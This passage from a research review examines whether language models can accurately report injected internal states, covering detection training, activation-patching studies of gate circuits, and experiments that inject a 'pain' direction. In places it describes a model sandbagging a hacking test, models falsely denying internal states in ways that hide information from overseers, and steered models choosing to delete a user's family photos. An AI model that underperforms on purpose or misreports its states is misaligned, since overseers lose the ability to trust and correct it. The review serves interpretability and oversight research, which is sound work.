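and answer "yes" when *s* is large enough. Here Σ describes how much the activations normally vary in each direction, so the formula gives less weight to directions where large changes are common. This is still only a weighted sum, which is easy for a network to learn.

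The trained detector worked mainly on vectors that pointed in directions similar to those in training. To test this, the researchers computed concept vectors by other methods and matched them in length. They compared directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Detection was 89% or higher for methods whose vectors had a cosine of about 0.8 or more with the training vectors, 64% for a method at 0.70, and at most 9% for methods below 0.3. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to recognise a family of directions rather than anomalies in general.

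Its failure to report random vectors is less surprising, because it had been trained to answer "no" to them. Ferrara's reporter had been trained to report random directions and did so reliably. The interventions in the two studies differed in other ways, but each model reported what its training data had labelled as a state. This suggests that training helped determine what the models reported as a state.

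Some of the necessary computation existed before training. In Gemma 2 9B, later layers transformed an injected vector in much the same way before and after training, but the direction that the original model's layers produced didn't trigger detection in the trained model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that fine-tuning redirected an existing computation toward a new output. If so, the network already carried information about the injection, and training connected it to the answer. This looks more like missing self-access that was easy to repair than like suppression.

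The training also had large side effects, so even an adapter that is small compared with the model can change its behaviour a great deal. Without any steering, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%. Since removing the refusal direction can by itself increase detection, some of Qwen's improvement may have come from weaker refusals. Gemma's score on a mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Running its adapter at half strength raised the score to 78.1% but reduced detection from 95% to 43%.

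### Comparing a model with a trained observer

Training could also produce accurate self-reports just by teaching a model facts about itself. To test this, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples to predict features of its own replies to prompts, such as the second character. They then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples to predict the same features of Llama's replies.

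On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a Llama model trained to predict it, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. This training included no new questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

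These results are good evidence that the models relied on something besides facts in the training data. They don't show that the models could report it before training, when their predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The 30,000 training examples may have taught them a new procedure, such as working out a reply internally and reading off its second character.

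Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their replies in this way. If so, Singh and colleagues' later objection applies, because simulating a reply needn't involve a second-order process. The models also have trouble meeting Song and colleagues' standard for privileged access, because an outsider could simply run Llama on the prompt and look at the second character.

The advantage was also absent where it would have been more useful. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer under pressure from a user 74.5% of the time, and the trained GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5% of the time. The models couldn't predict features of long replies, such as the name of a story's main character, and training didn't consistently improve their results on less similar tests of self-knowledge.

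### How to recognise a newly learned skill

Several tests can help distinguish an ability that training drew out from one that it taught.

| Test | Result that suggests an existing ability | Result that suggests a new skill |
|---|---|---|
| Learning curve | Accuracy jumps after a few examples | Accuracy rises as the examples cover more cases |
| Type of trained parameters | A constant vector is enough | Only parameters that respond to the activations work |
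| New concepts and new kinds of state | Reports also improve for unfamiliar kinds of state | Reports improve only for states like those in training |
| Identical visible text | Reports stay accurate | Accuracy falls to chance, so the model had learned to read clues |
| Same training on a model without access | That model doesn't learn to report | That model learns just as quickly |
| Disabling the original mechanism | The trained reports disappear | The trained reports continue |
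| Training that never rewards correct reports of the state | Accurate reports appear anyway | Accurate reports need labelled examples |

To compare learning curves, researchers need a measure of how much a model gains from its examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*)

where ℓᵢ is the model's error on example *i* before it has trained on that example, and *L* is its average error on new examples after training. Both are in bits: a correct answer to which the model gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p*. The sum therefore measures how much general information the model took from the training data.

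For self-report, the curve has to distinguish detection from a change in the threshold for answering "yes". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.2% on every trial has an error of about 9 bits on injected trials and almost none on sham trials. If half the trials are injected, the average is 4.5 bits. Learning to give "yes" and "no" equal probabilities would reduce this to 1 bit even if the model could not tell the trials apart, so only an average error below 1 bit is evidence of detection.

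A skill with many separate parts should take longer to learn. If each example shows one of ten equally common parts, a model needs about 29 random examples on average to see them all. But fast early learning doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can be enough to identify the right rule if it eliminates all the others, as in the tic-tac-toe game. Measuring an injected vector along a suitable direction is also a simple rule, so a model might learn it quickly from scratch. The final accuracies in the studies of the bias vector and of steering awareness don't measure how quickly those models learned.

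Tests on new concepts are common, and both the bias vector and the steering adapters passed them. They therefore hadn't just memorised individual concepts, but the researchers computed the new vectors the same way as the training vectors, so one general detector could handle both. Results on other kinds of state were poor. The bias vector made Gemma worse at recognising replies written for it, the steering adapters missed vectors in unfamiliar directions, and Ferrara found that training on some injected emotions didn't transfer to others.

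Failure to transfer is only moderate evidence of a new skill, because a hidden ability can also be confined to one task. In the auditing game, one model was underperforming only on the hacking test. When Taylor and colleagues trained it on other tests, it improved on those but not on the hacking test. By contrast, an honest model improved by 10 points on reasoning problems after training on a single programming example.

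The steering study met the identical-text requirement when it compared trials with the same prompt, because the injection came at the last token, before the model had written anything. Visible text could still interfere with naming. Correct naming fell to 70% when the researchers added text that hinted at a different concept.

The auditing game seems to be the closest anyone has come to giving the same training to a model known to lack access, and the honest models there sometimes improved too. For self-report, it is very hard to establish that a model lacks access. Researchers could instead train one copy of a model on ordinary concepts and another on random directions with made-up names, which no model could already know. If both copies learned equally quickly, the speed of learning wouldn't be evidence of an existing ability. Ferrara trained his reporter on random directions but didn't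 make this comparison.

Researchers could test whether the original mechanism still produces the reports by disabling Gemma's usual gate and evidence features while the bias vector is in place. If detection remained high, the vector would have created or opened a different route. In the existing analysis, late features take over from the gate, which suggests that it did.

If a model reports its states accurately after training that never rewarded accurate reports, that is better evidence that it already had the ability, because it can't have learned the link between state and report from labelled examples. Preference training against denial came close to meeting this condition, because it increased detection of injections without any examples of them. Adding noise to the weights would be a purer test, as long as researchers also ran sham trials and asked matched false questions.

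If such training fails, the result shows much less. Taylor and colleagues trained their underperforming models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden task performance didn't return, even though a single correct demonstration could restore it. Similarly, a model trained to stop denying internal states might still leave out information it has.

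## Where in the network a report is stopped, and when in training it arises

Prompts, refusal ablation and fine-tuning can each make a model report injections it previously denied, but none of them shows what produced the denial. To find out, researchers have to locate the parts of the network that produce it and change them. This is the most direct test for suppressed self-report because it can identify a component that blocks the report and show that information about the injection is still present while the report is blocked.

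The main method is *activation patching*. The researcher runs the same prompt with and without an injection and saves the activations from both runs. They then repeat one run and replace the output of a chosen component with its output from the other run. If the answer changes, the model's later layers must be using what that component produces, which a successful probe can't show.

### Evidence carriers and gates

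*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* applied this method to Gemma3-27B, with injections at layer 37 of 62. Each layer contains attention heads and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each token position separately. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP with its average output without an injection reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. No other MLP had as large an effect, and replacing whole attention layers made little difference.

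To see what the MLPs were computing, the researchers used *transcoders*, which approximate an MLP using many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected the 200 features that most strongly favoured "No" over "Yes" as the start of the answer, and called them *gates*. The strongest gate is in layer 45. In ordinary text, it is active around an emphatic "no", as in "I can't say no". In the experiment, it was most active without an injection, and either adding or subtracting a concept vector made it less active.

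In the ablation, the researchers reset the gates, which are features that favour "no", to the values they have when there is no injection. On injected trials, this turned the gates back up, so detection fell. Ablation usually means removing a feature, which for these gates should produce more "yes" answers. The researchers also did the reverse, giving the gates the lower values they have under injection on trials without one. The table shows how often the model claimed to detect something.

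| | Gates at uninjected values | Gates at injected values |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 0% | Up to 25.1% |
| Injection | 10.1% | 39.5% |

The gates account for most but not all of the effect. Gemma still reported about one injection in ten with the gates reset, and quiet gates alone produced fewer claims than a real injection. Those claims were false, so quiet gates make a "yes" more likely whether or not it is true.

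Resetting the gates had much less effect on forced identification, where the answer already begins with "Yes". Gemma's success at naming the concept fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%, which means the gates had blocked most reports without erasing the concept. But a model can name a concept without detecting the injection, so this result doesn't show that the information needed for a truthful "yes" was still available.

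Better evidence for that comes from the features that turn the gates down, which the researchers call *evidence carriers*. These features become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection. Some respond to particular concepts. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to "granite". Others respond to any of several concepts and are normally active around interjections or informal transitions.

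Each carrier contributes very little. The researchers had to reset about 441,000 of them to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, whereas resetting 200 gates lowered it more. Together, though, the carriers had a large effect on the strongest gate. Resetting them roughly doubled its activity for six example concepts, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950.

Gemma never detected "monuments", one of the six, but injecting it still produced signals that reached the gate and partly inhibited it. This is stronger evidence of suppressed self-report than a successful probe, because the network itself was using the signals. However, the strongest gate only partly explains why Gemma misses some concepts, since its activity had a correlation of just −0.23 with detection.

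### Gate heads and router heads

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* used a task that makes the withheld information easier to identify. The prompt lists ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the affected word's label or "none". The researchers read its choice from the scores for the first token of the answer, so the model can't rely on its own earlier wording and nobody has to grade a written reply.

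The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Averaged over six sets of labels, the models chose the right position on 54%, 44% and 66% of injected trials respectively, while guessing would give 10%. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers kept only concepts that each model had located well in an earlier round.

Two groups of attention heads affected the answer. The researchers searched the middle layers for 32 *gate heads* whose combined outputs most changed whether the model reported any position. In a later layer, they found one or two *router heads*, which attend to the token just after the injected word and influenced which position the model reported. When the researchers redirected this attention to a different word, the models reported that word's position 63%, 70% and 36% of the time.

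The researchers then combined the two interventions. In a run with an injection, they set each group of heads' outputs to those from a run either with or without an injection. The table shows how often the models answered "none".

| Gate heads | Router heads | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Unmodified | 38% | 25% | 24% |
| Injected | Uninjected | 49% | 32% | 38% |
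| Uninjected | Injected | 76% | 54% | 74% |
| Uninjected | Uninjected | 83% | 61% | 79% |

When the gate heads were uninjected, the models answered "none" two to three times as often as normal, even though the router heads still carried a location. This result is more convincing than the one from forced identification in the larger Gemma model, because a concept vector has no direct connection to a label such as "6".

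The opposite intervention only partly restored reports. When the researchers copied gate-head outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one, the three models reported a position on 42%, 69% and 63% of trials, compared with 62%, 75% and 76% for real injections. Also copying the router outputs raised the first two models to 50% and 74% but left Gemma, the third, at 62%. Other components must therefore contribute too, at least in Qwen and Gemma.

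The gate heads carry little information about location. When their outputs came from an injection at one position and the router outputs came from an injection at another, the models reported the router outputs' injection position on 38–40% of trials and the gate outputs' injection position on 3–5%.

These experiments show that gate heads can block a location from reaching the answer, but because the researchers set the gates themselves, they don't show that this happens when a model misses an injection on its own. To find out, the researchers could take trials on which the model wrongly answered "none" and replace the gate heads' outputs with those from a successful trial where the injection was at a different position. If the model then reported the correct position for the missed trial, the location must already have been available on that trial.

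Some misses probably begin earlier. Injecting concepts that the models located well produced only 8–22% larger changes in the main component of the signal that determines where gate heads attend than injecting concepts they located badly. But the heads picked up the changes from the well-located concepts 20–80% more strongly. The signal was present for the badly located concepts, but the gate heads picked it up poorly, which is closer to missing access than to suppression.

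The two studies found different kinds of component, but their results don't necessarily conflict. In the larger Gemma model, the researchers were still injecting the concept at the position where the answer began, so the signal didn't have to move between token positions. In the ten-position task, they injected it at an earlier token, so only attention could carry the signal to the answer.

Neither circuit necessarily handles naturally occurring states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* trained models to report low-level signals such as the activation of a single neuron. The attention heads that carried naturally occurring values overlapped only partly with those that carried values the researchers had inserted. Many of the heads that carried inserted values behaved like gates, attending to the relevant token only when there had been an intervention.

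### Did training hide an ability or create one?

Base Gemma answered "yes" on 42.3% of sham trials and on 39.5–41.7% of injected trials at all but the highest injection strength, which gives a d′ of about zero. Reluctance to answer "yes" can't explain this, because the model often answered "yes" even on sham trials. This is evidence against the idea that chat training merely taught Gemma to suppress reports of injections it detects, since the base model might then be expected to report them.

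The base model also seems to lack the circuit. Changing the MLP in layer 45 had no special effect on its answers, and the strongest gate responded much less to injections. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used a transcoder trained on the chat model, and if a model's answers don't depend on the injection, there is no detection to localise. The base model might also have had access to the information and a route for reporting it, but invented an AI character's reply without using them.

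The researchers also tested OLMo-3.1-32B after each stage of its training. They then further trained its supervised fine-tuned version on 5,000 ordinary preference pairs, changing one aspect of the training at a time. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

| Version or training | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Official version after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
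| Official version after DPO | +9.8 |
| New DPO training on the fine-tuned version | +14.4 |
| The same, with preferred and rejected replies swapped at random | +0.6 |
| The same, with every pair reversed | −21.8 |
| Supervised training on the preferred replies alone | −13.5 |
| DPO on the base model, without supervised fine-tuning | +8.4 |

Training on good replies wasn't enough; the model also had to learn to prefer them to worse ones. In the models with negative scores, injection made "yes" less common, so their answers depended on the injection. But this doesn't have to reflect any information about the injection, because it may have garbled some replies that would otherwise have counted as "yes".

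The subject of the preference pairs made little difference. Training on any one type, such as code, mathematics or multilingual text, produced some discrimination. Training without the safety examples gave a score of +11.5 instead of +14.4, a difference that could be due to chance. If those examples had been suppressing reports in OLMo, leaving them out should have raised the score.

These pairs contained no examples of injections, so much of the computation behind the model's reports probably existed already. Preference optimisation may have added a default "no" that signals from an injection could overcome, making "yes" rare on sham trials and therefore informative. The researchers haven't identified the mechanism, and preference training may not fully explain the result in Gemma. Their own preference training brought base Gemma to only +4.6, while the released chat model scores +38.2.

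There is also evidence that later training can hide an ability. Lindsey compared released Claude models with variants that shared the same base model but had been trained to avoid refusals. Some older released models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their variants did better. He concludes that kinds of training can differ in how well they draw out an underlying ability. This is compatible with the OLMo results, because training could create a useful default "no" and also make it too strong.

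### Acting on a preference before reporting it

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) studied preferences that a model learned during training, rather than states that researchers injected. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would choose. Each character had five hidden weights for features such as noise and price. The researchers chose the weights at random so that common sense wouldn't reveal them.

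The training data contained only choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature. They compared its answers with the weights estimated from its choices by logistic regression.

| | Checkpoint 1000 | Checkpoint 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the hidden weights and those implied by its choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation between the weights implied by its choices and those it reported | 0.25 | 0.83 |

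The model had largely learned the preferences by the earlier checkpoint but couldn't report them accurately. By the later checkpoint it could, without any training on self-report.

The location of the preferences in the network may explain the delay. When the researchers removed parts of the adapter layer by layer, the later checkpoint's behaviour changed five to six layers sooner than the earlier one's. They then tried to produce the same shift in Qwen3-14B. Training all 40 layers hadn't taught that model to report its preferences accurately, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made its reports much more accurate. Training only later layers didn't, so the improvement wasn't simply due to having fewer trainable parameters.

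Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model's existing mechanisms for putting preferences into words could use only preferences stored early enough in the network. If so, the early checkpoint lacked self-access, even though the preferences controlled its choices.

However, in a single training run, the 32B model's reports were fairly accurate throughout when the researchers let it reason before answering. Perhaps it could work out its weights by considering sample choices. If so, its failure without reasoning would come from not using an available method rather than from missing access. The delay may also be specific to some models. In a large Gemma 4 model, reports either became accurate as the choices developed or stayed poor.

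Two smaller Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, ended up reporting weights that tended to run opposite to their choices. Consistently reversed answers suggest that some information got through, as when a patient picks the wrong picture more often than chance on a memory test. The researchers offer only a speculative explanation.

### Testing for a shared cause

Even an accurate report may not come from the state it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass*, models trained on correct examples learned to report neurons' activations accurately on new text. But when the researchers replaced a neuron's value while the model was running, the reports often didn't match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to predict the value from other clues. Training them on replaced values largely fixed this.

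Atkinson and colleagues looked for a sign that a report depends on the preference behind it, without having to check the report. If a preference causes both a choice and an accurate report of it, the same parts of the network should matter for both. They trained 32 matched pairs of small adapters, each adapter on a new character. In each pair, the adapter built on the early checkpoint reported inaccurately and the one built on the later checkpoint reported accurately.

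For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to the choices and to the reports. The cosine similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

To test these estimates causally, the researchers switched on only the weight matrices that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

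The test works better for groups than for single models. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score above a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. The groups were also built on different checkpoints, which could differ in ways unrelated to self-report. Within the early checkpoint alone, similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.20 across 100 characters (95% interval 0.006 to 0.375).

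A version of this test could help explain why a model falsely denies a behaviour. If the parts of the network that produce the behaviour also strongly affect the denial, information about the behaviour is probably reaching the answer and getting lost or overridden there. Little overlap would be consistent with missing access, but Atkinson and colleagues warn that a low overlap score is not strong evidence that a report is inaccurate.

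### Suppression or an ordinary threshold?

Any system that answers yes-or-no questions needs something that produces "no" when nothing has happened. Gemma's gates may simply provide this default. They also make "no" more likely in ordinary text. In base Gemma, the strongest gate hardly responds to injections, and the model answers "yes" as often on sham trials as on injection trials. Without a default "no", Gemma's reports would be less accurate and no more candid.

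The gates also weaken as the injection gets stronger, so they behave like a threshold rather than a stock denial. Across a series of injected vectors running from the average missed concept towards the average detected one, detection rose along an S-shaped curve, as expected from a threshold.

Refusal training may add a separate obstacle, because removing the refusal direction raised detection but left the gates in place.

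Even an ordinary threshold can suppress a report if it is too strict. This might have happened with "Monuments", where signals from the injection reached the gate but didn't quiet it enough to change the answer. Whether Gemma had enough information for a reliable "yes" depends on how much the gate's activity varies between trials. If the activity is often just as low on sham trials, the evidence is weak and "no" is a reasonable answer. But if it is almost always lower after an injection, the model has usable information, and the threshold is too strict for that information to change the answer.

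Researchers could test this by turning the gates down by the same amount on every trial, using only concepts that Gemma normally misses. If "yes" answers rose sharply after injections but changed little on sham trials or matched false questions, that would show that the threshold had been suppressing accurate reports. If "yes" answers rose equally in all of these conditions, the gates would only have been preventing false reports.

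## All the tests on one state: injected pain

Most experiments on self-report apply one or two tests to each state, so their results are hard to combine. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara applied most of the tests to a single state. He injected a direction associated with pain, asked models about it in many ways, read it from their activations, tried an adapter that removes trained denial, and trained models to report it. The injection also changes what the models do, so a false report that nothing changed would hide information an overseer needs.

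### The pain direction

The direction comes from *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026). The researchers wrote 200 short descriptions of situations, each ending in "I feel:". Half describe pain, broadly defined to include injury, grief, humiliation, repeated failure and being forced to act against one's values. The other half are controls that describe fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless sensations or neutral facts. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two halves, which they calculated in 25 open-weight models. On sentences not used in the calculation, it separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.91 or more.

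The researchers' label for this direction, "pain", may not fit well. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. Averaging these over each sentence separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, without any network processing the sentences. Vocabulary alone can therefore account for much of the separation.

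In conversations, the direction responds more to insults and rejection aimed at the model than to a user's suffering. Word embeddings don't fully explain this gap, because they show a much smaller gap or a reversed one. But when Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles and read the activations where the user was about to reply, the gap was almost as large. The direction may therefore track harm to whoever speaks next rather than harm to the model in particular.

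Steering with the direction makes models write about worthlessness and failure. When Ferrara added it to Llama-3.1-8B at about the original strength, 9 of 10 completions contained words such as "guilty" or "ashamed". None of the 160 completions in that test, under any direction or strength, contained a word for physical pain. A model that called the state "sadness" might therefore be describing it fairly well and still be marked wrong.

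### What the injection does to choices

Tagliabue and colleagues gave models two buttons and told them to press one. At first, the larger models mostly didn't engage with the task. Qwen2.5-32B answered all eight questions about its own state with the statement that an AI has no feelings, so the researchers trained a low-rank adapter on 1,684 pairs of examples to remove this denial. Ferrara ran the task with and without the adapter. The table shows how often the models pressed a button that permanently deleted a user's poems and photographs of their children when the other button turned on a desk lamp.

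| Model | No injection | Pain | Sadness | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 80.2% | 29.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with the adapter | 0% | 83.4% | 15.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7% | 44.3% | 19.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter | 1.7% | 29.5% | 7.2% | 15.3% |

The difference between pain and sadness depends on what the other button does. When it did nothing, Qwen2.5-32B without the adapter deleted the photographs in 56.2% of trials under pain and 55.9% under sadness.

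These choices don't look like attempts to escape pain. When told that a button would relieve its pain with no downside, Tagliabue and colleagues' steered 32B model pressed it less often than the unsteered model did (56% against 86%). When asked separately which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts. The injection seems to disrupt the model's avoidance of harm without giving it a wish to cause harm.

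An injected state may affect a model's choices without being available for self-report. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models describe two meaningless "zones" without steering, then reprocessed the same text while adding a vector for good or bad feelings only during the turns about one zone. When the models later chose a zone with the steering off, the vector reliably shifted the choices of five of the seven models. It shifted their predictions about a person who had never visited either zone just as much. The models seem to have treated the feeling as a property of the zone, so a model that uses the state may still have nothing to report when asked how *it* feels.

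### Asking about the injected state

Ferrara tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, and ran both Qwen models with and without the adapter. He injected pain, sadness, fear or a random direction while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. In a new turn, he asked the model whether anything had changed and offered five answers: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing. He used 120 tasks, three wordings and four doses. A dose is the length of the injected vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream vector. The original study used a dose of about 0.6.

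He compared the reports with sham trials and with random directions that disrupted the output about as much as the pain direction did. In a text-only control, the model saw the same transcript, including its own altered answer, but no vector was injected at any point.

There were 36 combinations of model, wording and dose for Llama and the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In 35 of them, the model never answered "pain" when pain was injected. In the other, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials with injected pain, but it also did so in 3 of 120 from the text alone. The two versions of Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with injected pain.

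Llama did sometimes detect a change without identifying it. With the highest dose and a prompt about concept injection, it reported a change in 8 of 120 emotion trials but reported none in those 8 from the text alone. The reverse never happened.

Without the adapter, Qwen2.5-32B gave 17,640 reports and said in every one that nothing had changed. Because its answer never varied, its sensitivity is unknown. Ferrara therefore tried five other formats on the smaller models. Two offered a list of 11 lettered options, and a third offered only two options, so that the model couldn't answer "nothing". The fourth asked for a free description, and the fifth asked the model to complete the sentence "Right now I feel". The injected state didn't make any model name pain significantly more often than the text alone did in any of these formats.

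At the highest dose, injecting joy, calm, the ocean or music into Qwen2.5-7B raised the probability of the matching option more than that of any other option in 15% to 55% of tasks, depending on the state and the prompt, compared with 9% if the ranking were random. Pain and sadness never passed Ferrara's test for this effect.

The format can therefore register an injected state, and nothing seems to block all reports of such states. A narrower block on reports of distress is still possible, since Plisiecki and colleagues found that claims of warmth rose after chat training but claims of distress did not.

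### Asking while the injection continues

In the main experiment, the injection stopped before the model began its report, so the model had to rely on stored results from earlier tokens. Ferrara also tested keeping the vector on during the question and the answer. At about the original dose, Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter named pain in 1.9% of reports, and the other four versions never did.

At the highest dose, the models often stopped answering the question and wrote in the tone of the injected state. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, called itself "so damned worthless". Many of these replies contained no usable answer, so another model had to classify them. By that classification, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports.

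To test whether these were self-reports, Ferrara asked the same steered models to judge the tone of neutral passages presented as someone else's. Llama identified pain in 38.3% of them, so its apparent self-reports probably reflect a general tendency to talk about pain. Only Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter named pain more often when describing itself than when judging the passages, by 2.2 percentage points.

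The same comparison gave a different result for some other emotions. At the highest dose, Qwen2.5-32B without the adapter named fear in 15.8% of reports about itself and never in its judgements of the neutral passage. Across the models and doses, the models named sadness or fear more often for themselves than for the passage in 6 of 20 comparisons, and named sadness significantly less often for themselves in two.

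Ferrara also asked unsteered models to judge answers that models had written under the pain injection. They identified pain in 15% to 79% of the answers written at the highest dose. When Ferrara presented the same text as the model's own earlier answer and asked about the model's own state, unsteered models named pain in only 5 of 1,800 trials. Much of the reported "nothing" therefore comes from how models treat questions about themselves, since they often fail to mention even what an outside reader can infer from their words.

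### Removing the trained denial

If Qwen2.5-7B had access to the pain state but had been trained to deny it, removing the denial with the adapter should produce reports of pain after pain injections but not on sham trials. Instead, the adapter replaced one default answer with another. With the adapter and a prompt about concept injection, the model chose "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials in every condition, including sham trials. It never chose that answer without the adapter. It didn't name the injected pain in any trial of the main experiment.

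The adapter may also have exposed a slight ability to detect injections. When Ferrara injected random directions into the 32B model with the adapter, using the concept-injection prompt and doses above 0.6, the model chose the non-emotional answer 7 to 13 percentage points more often than from the text alone. "Non-emotional pattern" reasonably describes a random direction, so the model may have had some access to the fact that something had been disturbed.

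The adapter is only one way to weaken a denial. With it, the models learned to stop giving a particular kind of answer, but a different mechanism could still keep them from reporting pain.

### Reading the state and training a reporter

Linear probes recovered the missing information at the last token before the report, where they distinguished injected pain from injected sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy in all five versions. Their accuracy was 58% to 77% on the text-only transcripts, so most of the information came from the injection, not the altered words.

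A probe at the last layer could still tell seven conditions apart 99.5% of the time in Llama and 84% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, but the lettered answers hardly reflected this information. In Llama, injecting pain barely changed the log-probability of "pain" (−0.01), while injecting joy or the ocean raised that of the matching option by 1.06 and 2.22, respectively. In Qwen, injecting pain raised the log-probability of "pain" by 0.86, but injecting a random direction raised that of "something else" by 1.58. These shifts include any effect of clues in the altered text.

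Ferrara then used low-rank adapters to train the models to report the state, as he had in an earlier study of other interventions. He kept the visible text identical across conditions, so the models could learn the right answer only from their activations. On new tasks, the trained models named the injected emotion every time. Without this training, the same models never named pain, sadness or fear on the same transcripts. The measurement can therefore register a correct report, but the result doesn't show that the original models could have made one.

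To find out what the training had taught, Ferrara trained new reporters on pain, fear, joy, the ocean, bread and one random direction, then tested them on states they hadn't learned to report. When asked with the wording used in training, Qwen2.5-7B named the new states correctly in 0% to 6% of trials and the trained ones in 100%. It called sadness "pain" in every trial and anger "fear" in 70%. In both cases it chose the trained state whose direction was closest to the new one. It reported calm as nothing.

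Qwen did better with a first-person question it hadn't seen in training. Its accuracy was 51% for anger, 17.5% for sadness, 12.5% for calm and 7.5% for music. Llama named none of the new states under either wording. It called sadness "pain" in 80% of trials with the trained wording and 60% with the first-person question.

### Does missing access explain the silence?

The poor transfer is consistent with missing access. If the models already had a general but suppressed ability to report emotional states, training them to report pain, fear and joy might have let them report sadness and anger too. Their mistakes suggest that they instead learned to recognise particular directions.

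However, the training never rewarded the answers "sadness" or "anger", so it may have taught the models to avoid those labels. Qwen's better results with the first-person question suggest that this was part of the problem. Ferrara also tested only one split between trained and untrained states for each model.

In a second test, Ferrara tried to put the state directly where the model forms its answer. The pain vector was added to transcripts without any other injection, only at the token where the report begins and after one of seven layers. "Pain" became the top answer in at most 5 of 60 trials in Llama and 1 of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B, while guessing among the 11 options would give between 5 and 6. The untrained models evidently don't answer "pain" just because this vector is present at that position.

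But a vector at a single token may not resemble the state that builds up there after the model has processed a whole task under steering. Ferrara also didn't run a trained reporter on this version of the test. If one also failed, the untrained models' failure would be weak evidence that they lacked access.

### Does suppression explain it?

The last-layer probe results are consistent with suppression, because information about the injected state is still present when the model produces its answer, but they don't show that the model uses that information. Stronger evidence of suppression would be if the model's answers depended on the injected state but the model systematically avoided naming it.

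The two-option questions seem to show something like this. Ferrara compared the choices models made with the injected state to those they made from the text alone. In 162 comparisons, the state moved the choice significantly toward the injected label in 6 and away from it in 20. If the state had no effect, chance would produce about four of each.

A model that reliably avoided the injected label would need information about which label was correct. Below-chance scores can expose a feigned deficit for the same reason, as Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) explain in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*.

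Ferrara, though, counts a case as "away" if the model chose the injected label less often than it did from the text alone. In 14 of the 20 cases, the model still chose the injected label in most trials. After a strong fear injection, for example, Qwen2.5-7B chose "fear" over "sadness" in 73.3% of trials, compared with 89.2% from the text alone. In 16 of the 20 cases, the choices moved closer to an even split, which could happen if the injection made the model less certain or less sensitive to clues in its own words.

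The other four cases all come from Llama, and a fixed push toward one option can explain them. At two doses, the injection moved Llama's choices toward "fear" and away from "anger", whichever of the two Ferrara had injected. At two doses, it also moved them toward "joy" and away from "sadness", whichever of those he had injected. Each push counts as a move toward the injected label when he injected the favored option, and as a move away from it when he injected the other.

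Only one of the 20 cases involved injected pain. At the highest dose, Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter chose "pain" over "fear" in 45.8% of trials, compared with 59.2% from the text alone. A model that guessed on all 120 trials would score 45.8% or lower about one time in five. When Ferrara injected fear at the same dose, the model chose "pain" less often, in 35% of trials. A model that avoided the correct label would choose "pain" more often after a fear injection than after a pain injection.

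After Qwen2.5-7B pressed a harmful button that promised relief, it named pain in 5.8% of reports with the vector present and in 15.2% of reports from the same transcript without it. The injection clearly made reports of pain rarer. Injected sadness also made reports of a change rarer, so this looks more like a general push toward answering "nothing" than specific concealment of pain.

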